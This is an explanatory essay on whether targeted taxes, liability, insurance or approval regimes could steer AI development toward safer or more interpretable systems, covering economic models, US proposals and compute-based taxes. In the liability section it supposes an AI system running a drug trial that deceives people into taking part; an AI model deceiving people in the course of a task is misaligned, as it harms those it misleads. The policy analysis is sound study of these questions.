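# Could targeted taxes steer AI development toward more interpretable or safer systems?

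## What a targeted AI tax is and what has been proposed

A targeted AI tax falls more heavily on some AI systems than on others, giving developers a financial reason to build the kind that is taxed less. A government could use one to favour systems that do less harm, or systems whose workings people can understand (known as interpretable systems). Many countries already tax polluting cars more than cleaner ones, and some tax sugary drinks more than unsweetened ones, in the hope that both manufacturers and shoppers will respond. No known tax depends on how hard an AI system is to understand, but American legislators have proposed other kinds of AI tax during much of 2026, and a few scholars have outlined taxes that would depend on how a system behaves.

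### How a corrective tax works

When a driver buys petrol, the price covers the fuel, but nobody compensates the people on the pavement who breathe the exhaust. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who neither agreed to the activity nor are paid for bearing it. As Faivre and Cen recount in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920, with factory smoke as one of his examples, that a tax could correct this by making whoever causes the cost pay for it. Such a tax is called a corrective or Pigouvian tax.

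In a petrol tax, the tax base is what the government counts, which is litres of petrol. The rate is the charge on each unit, say 50 cents a litre. The taxpayer is the party legally liable for the tax, which may well be the fuel company even if drivers end up paying much of it at the pump. If a buyer is choosing between a car that burns 1,500 litres a year and one that burns 900, the tax is $750 a year on the first and $450 on the second. The $300 difference is the tax differential, and it gives the buyer a reason to choose the car that burns less. An extra registration fee of $300 on both cars would raise money without giving the buyer a reason to prefer either one.

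Faivre and Cen point out that a tax base can steer people only if records can verify it and the taxpayer can reduce it. The rate should be close to the cost that one more unit imposes on others. Using taxes to steer behavior is common. Avi-Yonah (2025) estimated in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, a lecture at Marquette University's law school, that about 150 of the roughly 5,000 pages of the US tax code would be enough to raise revenue and move money from rich to poor, and that the rest encourages some activities and discourages others.

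### Opacity, secrecy and danger

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If a bank's program rejects everyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their income, someone can open the code and find the line responsible. Systems like ChatGPT instead rely on a neural network, a set of numbers, often many billions of them, that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Nobody picks these numbers. A training procedure starts them off at random and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the output. The developer can print every number and still be unable to say why the system gave one answer rather than another. This opacity arises because each number affects a vast range of answers. Avi-Yonah gives the example of a lawyer who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The program's makers did not intend this, but they "don't fully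 understand what the program does internally". Researchers can recover parts of the explanation, but it is unclear whether they can do so reliably enough to fill in a tax return.

Customers who dislike a black box can decline to buy one, so the case for a tax has to rest on harm to other people. A person whom a chatbot wrongly accuses of a crime did not choose the chatbot, and a patient whose hospital uses one usually didn't either. When nobody can trace how an error arose, the developer cannot be sure of having fixed it, and a court cannot easily tell carelessness from bad luck. Faivre and Cen list eight costs that AI may impose on outsiders, from higher electricity bills to catastrophic risk. They are probably right to leave out opacity, because it hurts outsiders mainly by hiding other harms until late. A tax on opacity would therefore charge for a lost chance to detect those harms, which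 is much harder to price than exhaust.

Secrecy is a separate problem from opacity. Some companies let anyone download the numbers that make up their models, so the models are no longer secret, but they are still opaque. A lender that hides a ten-line scoring formula has an understandable system that outsiders cannot see. A disclosure rule would reveal the lender's formula but would not make the downloadable models easier to understand.

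Danger is a separate property from opacity. *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) cites AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, as a system whose own programmers do not understand how it reaches its goal. Yet AlphaGo does not seem to injure anyone. A short piece of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, does injure people, though any competent programmer can read its code. A tax on opacity would apply to AlphaGo but not to the ransomware. A legislature worried about danger might still tax opacity as a measurable proxy for harm it cannot measure directly, but it would need some evidence that more opaque systems tend to be more dangerous.

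### The "alignment tax", and three ways to draw the line

AI researchers have long used the phrase "alignment tax" to mean the performance a developer loses by making a system safe, not a tax collected by a government. The safer system may refuse more requests, run more slowly or cost more to train. In money terms, this loss is a safety cost gap, the profit a developer gives up by choosing the safer or more interpretable of two designs. A developer who cares only about profit will switch to that design only if the tax differential, the extra tax on the other design, exceeds the gap. If an opaque model would earn $100 million and an interpretable one $90 million, the differential must exceed $10 million. A tax of $50 million on each would not change the developer's choice, because the opaque model would still earn $10 million more.

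A government could tax AI systems according to their opacity, computing power or risk class. An opacity tax would rise as a system's interpretability score fell. A compute tax would charge for the arithmetic operations used to train a model, the hours that chips spend running it, or the tokens it processes (units of text, each roughly a short word or part of one, by which AI companies usually bill). It would use computing power as a proxy for risk, on the theory that bigger models can do more damage. Under a risk-class tax, officials would sort systems or their uses into classes, much as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 does for regulation, and set a rate for each class. An inspector could read computing power from a data centre's records, but would need to make a legal judgement to assign a class and a scientific measurement to score opacity.

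### What legislators want from AI taxes

Of these, only the tax on computing power has much presence in American politics, and the motive there is mostly to raise money. The fullest list of options is Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), which a policy centre at Vanderbilt University published in October. Ten of the 34 options fall on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products and four on employers who automate; the last five are general reforms such as a wealth tax. Some options target a harm, such as the taxes on data-centre emissions and surveillance advertising, but none of the 34 headings mentions opacity or the safety of a model. The nearest is "AI personhood", the legal device on which Avi-Yonah's plan depends. Ramzanali's stated aims for AI taxes are similar in spirit: they concern fair shares, the costs that data centres impose on their neighbours,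 layoffs, speculative investment and concentrated power.

The plans in Congress look similar. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar's token tax would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use technology profits to address job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed an excise tax (a tax on one specific good or activity) on the energy that data centres use. In August, Senator Ron Wyden released a white paper through the Senate Finance Committee (2026) that proposes removing data centres' existing tax breaks and adding a new levy, citing energy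 prices, drained resources and workforce upheaval. At the state level, Virginia's lawmakers have already approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

Jobs get so much attention because the federal government relies heavily on taxing wages. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief from the research organisation RAND, estimates that taxes on labour provide two-thirds of federal revenue; Ramzanali says about three-quarters. When a company replaces an employee with software, the government loses the tax on that employee's wages. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, objects to taxing AI. He said in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that a tax would slow AI down and send it elsewhere.

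One proposal has the structure of a targeted tax but applies it to buildings. It would stop owners of AI data centres from writing off construction costs immediately. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, says owners could keep the write-off if the building had a Gold or Platinum certificate under LEED, a rating system for energy and environmental efficiency. Two data centres doing identical work would therefore face different tax bills because of their design, and an outside certificate would determine which bill applied. Replacing the building's energy certificate with a safety certificate for the model would create a fully targeted AI tax, though the LEED version has the advantage of using a certificate that already exists.

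The goal of raising revenue also conflicts with the goal of steering development. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, observe that a tax which sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down. Taxing some designs more than others reduces this conflict, because developers can switch designs and keep building AI. But if every developer moved to the lightly taxed design, the extra revenue would disappear, which could leave a funding gap if Congress had already promised the money to child care.

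### What the tax is for decides what it should fall on

Faivre and Cen, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, offer the most systematic treatment of targeted AI taxes so far. They distinguish taxes that discourage harmful activity by making it more expensive, taxes that redistribute AI's gains to the people it harms, and taxes that pay for oversight. They argue that a levy on the industry would fund oversight more steadily than yearly appropriations, and point to the fees that tobacco companies already pay towards their own regulation. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave the AI research programmes of the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million, including up to $10 million for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

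A tax's purpose determines its base. A corrective tax should fall as close as possible to the harmful act. A redistributive tax should fall on the gains, measured as profits or revenue, and need not track each harm. A levy for oversight can be based on whatever makes oversight necessary, such as the computing power used in training. Much confusion in the current debate comes from expecting one tax to serve all three purposes. A windfall tax on AI profits might pay for retraining workers, but it would take the same share from a careful developer as from a reckless one with equal profits.

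Faivre and Cen are cautious about using taxes to make AI safer. For the risks of very large models, they suggest taxing excess profits, but concede that such a tax is not based on any particular harm. They consider cutoffs by model size brittle. Their proposal closest to a targeted tax would exempt firms, or lower their taxes, if their systems do well on set tests of safety, fairness or privacy. They warn that a firm might pass these tests while changing little about the underlying risk. They also doubt that privacy loss and discrimination should be taxed at all, because a tax suggests that some amount of either is acceptable if a firm pays for it. The legal scholars Eyal and Arbel have argued for tax credits for safety.

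They favor taxation partly because it can put a price on measurable quantities without settling contested definitions or dictating how engineers should build. This is clearly true of a tax on electricity, which is already metered. The argument fails for a tax on opacity, because the tax base would be opacity itself, whose definition is contested.

### Avi-Yonah's harm-based tax

Avi-Yonah, a professor of tax law at the University of Michigan, and three co-authors have proposed the most developed plan for steering AI through taxation. They would tax "autonomous" AI, which they define as AI that neither its programmers nor its owner can "dictate, replicate, or predict", because it learns from its own experience. They intend this to include ChatGPT. The definition is close to a legal definition of opacity, but it determines only which systems are taxed. The amount of tax would depend on how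 much harm a system does.

Under Avi-Yonah's proposal, a company would be strictly liable, without proof of fault, for whatever its AI does, unless it moved the AI into a shell company with no other assets. Avi-Yonah expects every developer to do this, as firms with asbestos businesses once did. The law would then treat the AI as a legal person, much as it treats a corporation, and tax its income. The tax rate would rise with the AI's score on a harm index, modeled on the environmental, social and governance ratings that investors use to compare companies. The owner would calculate the score, and the US Internal Revenue Service would audit it. The score for false statements could be the percentage of answers the AI makes up, and the score for copyright could be the amount of protected work it uses. Countries would tax according to where the users live, since servers and programmers can move.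 Avi-Yonah thinks a perfect tax of this kind would raise no revenue, because the harm would have stopped.

The paper favors this over lawsuits, which are slow (writers' copyright claims against Google over its book scanning took ten years) and which most victims can't afford. It also favors this over a tax on data, because using more data tends to increase copyright and privacy problems but can reduce false statements, so a single rate on data would penalize an improvement. This objection to a data tax is sound, and it applies to crude proxies in general.

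Under this plan, a developer who made a system half as opaque would save nothing unless its harm score also fell. The shell company is attractive because it shields the parent company from victims' claims. That shield weakens deterrence, and the tax would have to make up for the loss before it added any deterrence. The tax also falls on income, so the reward for improvement depends on profit. If an AI earns $200 million, an improvement that lowers its rate from 30 to 20 per cent saves the owner $20 million, but it saves nothing in a year when the AI runs at a loss. Ramzanali noted in October 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all unprofitable and paid no federal corporate income tax.

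In an interview with Michigan Law, Avi-Yonah describes a variant in which the AI has its own bank account and instructions to maximise the balance by lawful means. Avoiding harm would keep its tax rate down and so leave more money in the account. But an AI that reliably followed those instructions would be too controllable to meet the definition of autonomous AI. Avi-Yonah's main worry is who would set the scores. He would prefer an outside agency because he is reluctant to give the tax authority that much power.

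Another tax scholar, Harpaz, whose article TaxProf Blog (2026) reviews, objects that people would still bear the burden of a tax on an AI "person". This objection is weaker against a tax meant to steer, since the owner has to bear the cost to have a reason to change the design. Harpaz also makes the stronger objection that Congress would have to create a new kind of legal person and decide which systems qualify before anyone could collect such a tax.

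## How high the tax should be, and how well a proxy can stand in for harm

The textbook rate for a corrective tax is the marginal external cost, the harm that one more unit of the taxed activity does to outsiders. Suppose a company could run five computing jobs that would earn it $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1, and that each job does $2.50 of harm to the neighbours. At a tax of $2.50 a job, the company runs only the three jobs whose earnings exceed the harm. If the tax were $1.50, the company would also run the $2 job, which does more than $2 of harm. A tax of $3.50 would stop the $3 job, even though it earns more than the harm it does.

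The same rule sets the tax differential between two designs. If an opaque model would do $12 million more harm than an interpretable one, its developer should pay $12 million more in tax. A developer for whom the interpretable model costs $10 million more will then switch. If the extra harm is only $6 million, the differential should be $6 million, and the same developer will keep the opaque model. Under textbook theory that is the right outcome, because switching would cost more than the harm it prevented. A corrective tax therefore doesn't guarantee that developers choose the safer design.

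Baumol and Oates (1971) observed in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* that the rule had rarely proved feasible, since regulators seldom know the marginal damage. They suggested picking an acceptable level of pollution first and then adjusting the charge until polluters reached it. This works for a river, where an inspector can sample the water every month and see whether the charge is too low. It is much less useful for a rare disaster, because a few years would probably pass without one whether the risk was tiny or fairly serious.

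Experts disagree about the size of the harm from AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who like Hinton have won the Turing Award, call such fears overblown. This disagreement makes a large difference to the tax rate. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, more than any company could pay, and a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing it, the tax should be $10 billion. If the chance is one in 100,000, the tax should be $100 million.

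### A test release, then a decision

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed how these difficulties affect a tax. Their model has one developer, a population of households and two periods, the short run and the long run. In the short run, the developer decides how many households may use its product, from a small beta test to a full release. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is, and a test above a certain size always does. In the long run, everyone sees the results, and the developer either sells to the whole population or withdraws the product. Because it has no competitors, it charges each user the full amount the product is worth to them.

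Some of the harm falls on users, who will pay less for a product they expect to hurt them. The rest falls on everyone and grows with the number of users. The economists' example is social media that polarises politics, which affects people even if they close their accounts. The developer bears only one person's share of this wider harm, and it also expects less harm than society does.

In a small example of the model, a product is worth 20 to each user, and there are 9 households plus the developer. Society expects each additional user to bring a harm of 3 to each of these ten people, while the developer expects a harm of 1. By society's estimate, one more user does a total harm of 30 for a benefit of 20, so releasing the product is wrong. Without a tax, the developer releases it anyway, because it counts only the harm of 1 that it expects to suffer itself. It would release the product even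 if it shared society's estimate, because 3 is still far below 20.

### Taxing harm after it happens

One remedy is a tax on realised harm, which charges the developer for the damage households actually suffer. Under Proposition 3 of the model, this tax works perfectly if the developer and society hold the same beliefs. A developer that also expected a harm of 3 would expect to pay 27 in tax for each user and to suffer 3 itself. The total, 30, equals the social cost, so the developer would keep the product off the market. It would also choose the right size of test. The government would only need to measure the harm afterwards, not predict it.

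The optimistic developer expects a tax of 9 and a harm to itself of 1. The total of 10 is less than the 20 the product is worth, so it releases the product. The final bill would be correct, but the developer decides based on the bill it expects. Tripling the rate would stop this developer by raising its expected cost to 28. But it would also stop a developer that correctly expected the same harm from a safer product worth 20, which ought to go on sale. A regulator can't choose the right multiple unless it can tell the two developers apart.

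Even if the developer and society agree about the risk, a tax on realised harm can still fail when the harm is larger than the developer can pay. Suppose the expected harm of 3 comes from a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that does 300 of harm to each person. After the disaster, the developer would owe 2,700 per user but could pay only the 20 per user it has taken in. Its expected tax is therefore 0.2 instead of 27. Adding its own expected harm of 3 gives 3.2, so it releases the system even though it accepts society's view of the danger. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues cap what the developer can pay at each period's sales revenue and find that taxes on realised harm then fail in both periods.

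### Taxing expected harm

The government could instead set the tax in advance, based on society's estimate. The developer would then owe 27 for each user whether or not any harm followed, and its optimism would not lower the tax. It also expects to suffer 1 itself, so its total cost would be 28 and it would withdraw the product.

A small error remains, because the developer underestimates the harm to itself by 2 and so counts a social cost of 28 instead of the true 30. It would therefore release a product worth 29, which it should not. Under Proposition 4, the government can correct this by adding the missing 2 to the tax, raising it to 29, provided it knows what the developer believes. In a revised version of the model, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) also allow for a developer who is not harmed by its own product, in which case this correction disappears.

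The developer's incentive to test also needs a correction. Suppose the test results would leave society expecting a harm of either 1 or 5, with equal odds. If the harm is 1, the product costs society 10 per user and yields 20, a gain of 10. If it is 5, the product should never go on sale. Society therefore values the information at 5 per user, since it has an even chance of gaining 10. The developer is sure that the harm is 1 and expects the test to confirm this, so it values the information at the full 10. It will want too large a test, and every extra tester exposes everyone else to the product while the test runs.

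How far a developer's test exceeds the best size for society depends on how the chance of learning something rises with the number of testers. In the model, that chance is proportional to the number of testers raised to a power below one, so each new tester adds less than the one before. If the power is one half, a developer that values the information twice as much as society does wants four times as many testers as is best for society, up to the number that guarantees an answer. The first-period tax has to remove this excess, so it too depends on what the developer privately hopes to gain.

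A regulator cannot observe how much harm a developer expects, so it would have to ask. Developers who expect more harm pay less tax, which gives an optimistic developer a reason to overstate the harm it expects. In the earlier example of a product worth 29, an honest developer that expects a harm of 1 faces a tax of 29, for a total expected cost of 30, and withdraws. If it claims to expect a harm of 3, the tax falls to 27 and its expected cost to 28, so it goes ahead.

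Proposition 5 describes the best that a linear tax, a fixed amount per licence sold, can do when developers' beliefs are hidden. In the second period, the regulator still gets every release decision right by charging nothing for a beneficial product and taking the entire price of a harmful one, so the tax is in effect a permit system. Only the size of the test is wrong, because the same rate applies to all developers. The regulator chooses a rate that is right on average, but very optimistic developers still test on too many people, and the tax makes more cautious ones test on too few.

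### Why approval does better in the model

Under Proposition 6, the regulator replaces the tax with a cap on the number of testers, set at the level that is best for society. After seeing the results, it either permits full sale or orders the developer to withdraw. This achieves the best possible outcome whatever the developer believes. An untaxed developer bears only its own tenth of the harm, so it always wants at least as large a test as is best for society and tests up to the cap. For a tax to do as well, the regulator would have to know how strongly each developer would respond to it. The cap also avoids the problem of limited funds, since nobody has to pay.

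Regulators already use versions of this procedure. Britain's financial regulator opened a "sandbox" in 2015, where firms try out products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 others have followed. Companies sometimes use one voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues' 2026 revision gives the example of Anthropic, which released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026 to learn about its risks.

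How much this result should count against taxes depends on the model's assumptions. The losing tax is linear, and the economists note that a discontinuous tax could copy the regulation exactly. Such a tax has a notch, a point where a tiny change in the tax base causes a jump in the tax owed. It would charge nothing to a developer that picked the right number of testers and confiscate the gains of any other developer. A large enough subsidy for the right choice would do the same. So the model shows that a flat charge per licence does worse than a well-chosen limit, but not that taxes in general do worse than rules. Still, to set the discontinuous tax, the regulator must already know the right number of testers, and it could simply announce that number instead.

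A more troubling assumption is that the regulator knows society's expected harm, the 3 in the example, and that outcomes should be judged by this figure. If the developer is right and the harm is 1, the social cost is 10 and the regulator has blocked a product worth 20, which still counts as a success in the model. Real regulators have no agreed figure, and if they are as unsure as everyone else, approval has many of the same problems as a tax on expected harm.

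The model also has only one developer with one product. It therefore omits competition to reach the market first, as well as the choice between a safer and a more dangerous design, which is the choice a targeted tax is meant to influence. Guerreiro and colleagues point to work by the economist Joshua Gans that does study regulation across different technological paths with uncertain harms. Gans found that a tax set in advance, with no restriction on its form, achieves the best outcome in that setting. The case for approval over taxation is therefore better established for the decision to release than for the choice of design.

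Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles changed their ranking of policies as they changed their model. In an earlier discussion paper with the same title, they concluded that approval or compulsory testing was not enough, and favoured testing combined with liability for harm. In the 2026 revision, they accept that prices work well if developers know much more than regulators, both groups mostly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce payment for damage. They associate those conditions with American policy, which relies on lawsuits after the fact, and their own recommendation with Europe's bans and sandboxes.

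### Legal liability as a price on risk

A developer that must compensate everyone its product hurts faces the same incentive as one that pays a tax on realised harm, except that the money goes to victims instead of the treasury, and the victims have to sue for it. As the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*, American law does not yet impose this liability on AI companies. Most plaintiffs would have to prove negligence by showing that the company skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. In car accident cases, courts consider whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the driver needed such a large car. They would probably be just as reluctant to consider whether a company should have released a model it did not understand.

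Weil would apply strict liability to advanced AI, as the law already does to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. A company might then have to pay for harm its model caused even if it had followed every known safety practice. Weil suggests that the responsible course could be to hold back a model until there are better tools for understanding how it works internally, and strict liability would give the company a financial reason to wait.

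It would not help with harm that the company could not afford to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible, and proposes charging for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial tricks people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The court would award damages for those injuries and add punitive damages for the much larger disaster that the same deceitful behaviour might have caused.

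This depends on near misses being common. If the company and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion, and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for a catastrophe costing up to $10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit falls to $100 billion. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, an approval system like the one for medicines may be needed as a backstop.

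Liability doesn't solve the problem of optimism either. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the damages formula is meant to make developers expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. In the worked case, that calculation led the developer to expect a bill of 9 and release. Weil is less worried by this than Guerreiro and colleagues, because Weil thinks the companies understand their systems far better than any regulator does. The dispute is about whether confident developers are better informed or merely hopeful, and there are probably some of each.

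Compulsory insurance could get round this. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which Weil was to propose insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Because the insurer would have to pay the claims, it would set the premium by its own estimate of the risk, and the developer's optimism would not lower it. The premium would then be much like a tax on expected harm, except that a private company would set the rate. The difficulty is finding an insurer, since major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies, according to Guerreiro and colleagues.

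Weil concedes that nobody could sue over AI-driven misinformation or election interference, and that a court could hardly hold one laboratory responsible for provoking a rival into a careless release. A tax would not require a plaintiff, though the government would still need some way to measure the harm.

### Prices, limits and taxes on use

Guerreiro and colleagues' comparison of taxes and caps continues an old debate. A regulator can set a price and let companies choose how much to do, or set the amount and let companies bear the cost of complying. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the regulator is unsure of the companies' costs. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) restates his rule that a price does better than a limit if the marginal benefit of control has a gentler slope than its marginal cost, and worse if it has a steeper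 one.

A tax is a better choice than a firm limit for computing in data centres, because each additional chip-hour uses about as much electricity as the last and does roughly the same harm. If the regulator misjudges the companies' costs and they do more computing than it planned, each extra hour still does only the usual harm, and the company has paid for it. But if AI systems are fairly harmless up to some level of ability and disastrous beyond it, a firm limit is safer. With a tax, a company might exceed that level because doing so was cheaper than the regulator thought.

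A price suits climate change better than a limit does, because the harm depends on the stock of gases built up over many decades, and one year's excess makes little difference. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, estimated that a price on greenhouse gases would produce several times the expected net benefits of a limit. Some AI harms, such as the steady accumulation of false text online, may follow the same pattern, but a single release that gave thousands of people the means to make a biological weapon would not.

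Weitzman described prices and limits as special cases of one payment schedule, in which a price is a straight line and a limit is a penalty that grows rapidly with the distance from a target. A legislature can choose something in between, such as a tax that rises steeply with a model's size. The discontinuous tax in Guerreiro and colleagues' appendix is an extreme example of such a schedule.

All this assumes that the tax falls on roughly the right thing. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) modelled a risky technology that many sectors can adopt while society learns how dangerous it is. In the model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose. Companies that do not bear all the damage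 adopt it inefficiently. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman found that treating every sector alike helps but is generally not enough. They tentatively recommend taxing machine learning and restricting its use in particular sectors, according to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*.

A single tax rate falls short when AI does more harm in some uses than in others. If an hour of AI use does 1 unit of harm in film editing and 9 in running a power grid, a tax of 5 on both discourages useful editing and still allows grid uses that do more harm than good. The tax would have to vary with some measure that distinguishes the two uses, and the government would need a way to check whether the measure it chose does that.

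### How to grade a proxy

Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, found a simple way to test how well a taxable quantity stands in for harm. They use a regression across a set of products, which fits the straight line that best predicts the harm each unit does from the quantity the government can tax. Under certain conditions, this line is also the best linear tax. The regression's R-squared, a standard measure of fit that runs from 0 for a useless line to 1 for a perfect one, is the share of the possible welfare gain that the tax captures.

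The waste from taxing a product wrongly grows with the square of the error, so an error of 4 causes four times as much waste as an error of 2. Regression fits the line that minimizes the sum of squared errors, so it also gives the linear tax with the least waste.

The "possible gain" is how much an ideal tax, which matches each product's harm exactly, would improve on a uniform tax at the average level of harm, not on having no tax at all. R-squared therefore measures only the benefit of taxing products differently, which is the part of interest for a targeted tax. It leaves out whatever good the uniform tax does by shrinking the market as a whole.

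Consider five AI systems that used 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of computing power, with two possible patterns of harm.

| Computing power | Harm, pattern A | Best linear tax, A | Harm, pattern B | Best linear tax, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3.2 |

In pattern A, the average harm is 4. With a uniform tax of 4, the squared errors add up to 50. The best linear tax charges 2 per unit of computing power, minus a fixed 2, and cuts that total to 10. R-squared is therefore 40/50, or 0.8. The proxy is good, but it still overcharges the fourth system by 50% and undercharges the dangerous one.

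Pattern B has the same harms in the middle, but the most dangerous system is now the smallest, perhaps a specialised model for designing toxins. R-squared falls to about 0.16, and the best linear tax on computing power now goes down by 0.8 with every extra unit. A legislature that set out to tax big models would not enact that. If it chose a tax that rose by 1 per unit while raising the same average amount, the squared errors would total 64.8, against 38.8 for the uniform tax, so targeting by size would waste about two-thirds more than not targeting at all.

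In pattern B, harm exactly equals computing power for four of the five systems, but the one exception is enough to give the proxy a poor grade. This should worry anyone who wants to tax AI by size, because the most alarming harms are rare and extreme, and the proxy's grade depends almost entirely on which systems cause them. Researchers can measure how closely computing power follows ability, but the regression needs data on harm, and for catastrophic risks those data would be guesses.

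Real proxies vary widely in how well they track harm. In a 2018 working paper, Jacobsen and colleagues compared the fuel-economy ratings of American cars with the carbon dioxide that each model emitted over its lifetime. The R-squared was only 0.29, because some models cover far more miles than others before people scrap them. A policy based on the ratings recovers between a quarter and a third of the gain available to one that also considers how long cars last. Errors in the laboratory test behind the ratings mattered much less. A policy based on the older, noisier version of that test still obtained more than 95 per cent of the gain. This is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to score interpretability, because a noisy measurement of the right thing can work better than an exact measurement of something only loosely connected to the harm.

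R-squared is a reliable guide to how well the tax works only under fairly strict conditions. The harm from each product must stay the same when the tax is introduced, and buyers must respond to price in a roughly linear way. The errors in the tax must also be unrelated to how strongly demand for a product responds to price and to how readily buyers swap one product for another. If the customers of a heavily overtaxed model are the most willing to switch to an undertaxed and more dangerous rival, R-squared overstates how well the tax works.

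The method assumes that the list of products is fixed, which is its most doubtful condition for AI because a targeted tax is meant to change what developers build. Once computing power costs more, developers will look for ways to get the same abilities from less of it, and the earlier relation between computing power and harm may no longer hold. A low R-squared from before the tax is therefore a reason to doubt the proxy, but a high one is only weak evidence that the proxy will work after the tax is introduced.

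### What happens to the work nobody scores

Even a proxy that predicts harm well can mislead once money depends on it. In a 1991 article, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a worker with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a strong reward for the measured task draws effort away from the others. For example, if a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, they may raise scores but do less to encourage curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about the unmeasured work should often weaken the reward for the measured work, and in some cases pay a flat wage.

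A developer's safety staff are in much the same position. Suppose a company has 100 engineers, half of them making its model easier to interpret and half looking for dangerous abilities that no official test covers. If a tax credit pays for each point on an interpretability score, moving 30 engineers from the second group to the first would be an ordinary business decision. The score would rise, but the company might well miss a dangerous ability. This harm depends on the two kinds of work competing with each other. If better interpretability tools also helped the other engineers find dangerous abilities, the credit would improve both.

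Punitive damages for near misses have a similar weakness. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a defender of such damages grants that companies might eliminate the near misses without doing much about the catastrophe. The suggested remedy is to weight the damages by how strongly reducing the small harm also reduces the large one. A tax on a partial score needs a similar adjustment. The rate should be lower than the estimate of harm alone would justify when the measured work competes with safety work that no one can measure.

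## Taxing computing power and tokens

Computing leaves records at every stage of an AI system's life. A manufacturer sells chips, a data centre buys electricity to run them, a developer uses them to train a model, and customers pay for the tokens the model processes. A government could charge a tax at any of these points, and each tax would cover some companies and activities and miss others.

### From the chip to the token

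Chips are the easiest to count, because the manufacturer, the buyer and often a customs office all record each sale. Ramzanali lists a tax on data centres' computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. Suppose a government charges a $3,000 tax on a chip that will run for 30,000 hours. The tax comes to 10 cents an hour whether the chip trains a dangerous model or screens X-rays, so once the buyer has paid, it gives them no reason to prefer one use to the other. It also does not apply to chips sold before the law took effect.

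A tax on chip-hours would apply to the use of chips. Cloud companies already bill by the hour, so their invoices could serve as tax records. But a tax on purchased cloud computing would miss developers that own their data centres, as Google does. At a rate of 10 per cent, a developer renting $1 billion of computing would owe $100 million, while a rival doing the same work on its own machines would owe nothing. To tax both, the government would have to rely on owners' logs of their own use. It would also need a way to compare hours on old and new chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for tracking how AI companies use their chips, suggests converting all use into hours on a standard chip such as Nvidia's H100.

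Even when a developer owns all its equipment, the utility keeps an independent record of how much electricity it uses. Virginia's new tax on data centres is based on this metered use. Faivre and Cen point out that separating AI from other computing is much harder. Their example is the electricity used to produce search results, which may later become training data for a model. A tax on all metered electricity charges a video-streaming service and an AI developer the same rate per kilowatt-hour. That is reasonable if the aim is to relieve the grid, since the neighbours' bills rise whatever the servers are doing. But electricity use is a poor proxy for dangerous AI, and it gets worse as chips improve. If a new chip does twice as many operations per kilowatt-hour, the tax on each operation halves.

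Even a tax aimed at the grid requires a choice of what to tax. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on consumption rewards efficiency, while a tax on reserved capacity rewards steady demand. Ohio's utility regulator already makes large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 60 still pays for 85, so under that rule it saves nothing by cutting its use further.

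Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is closer to what worries people about large models. No outside meter records it, so an auditor would have to calculate it from the developer's logs of which chips ran, for how long, and how heavily they were used. A tax on training compute would not cover the computing used to serve users, and it would cover failed experiments only if the law counted them.

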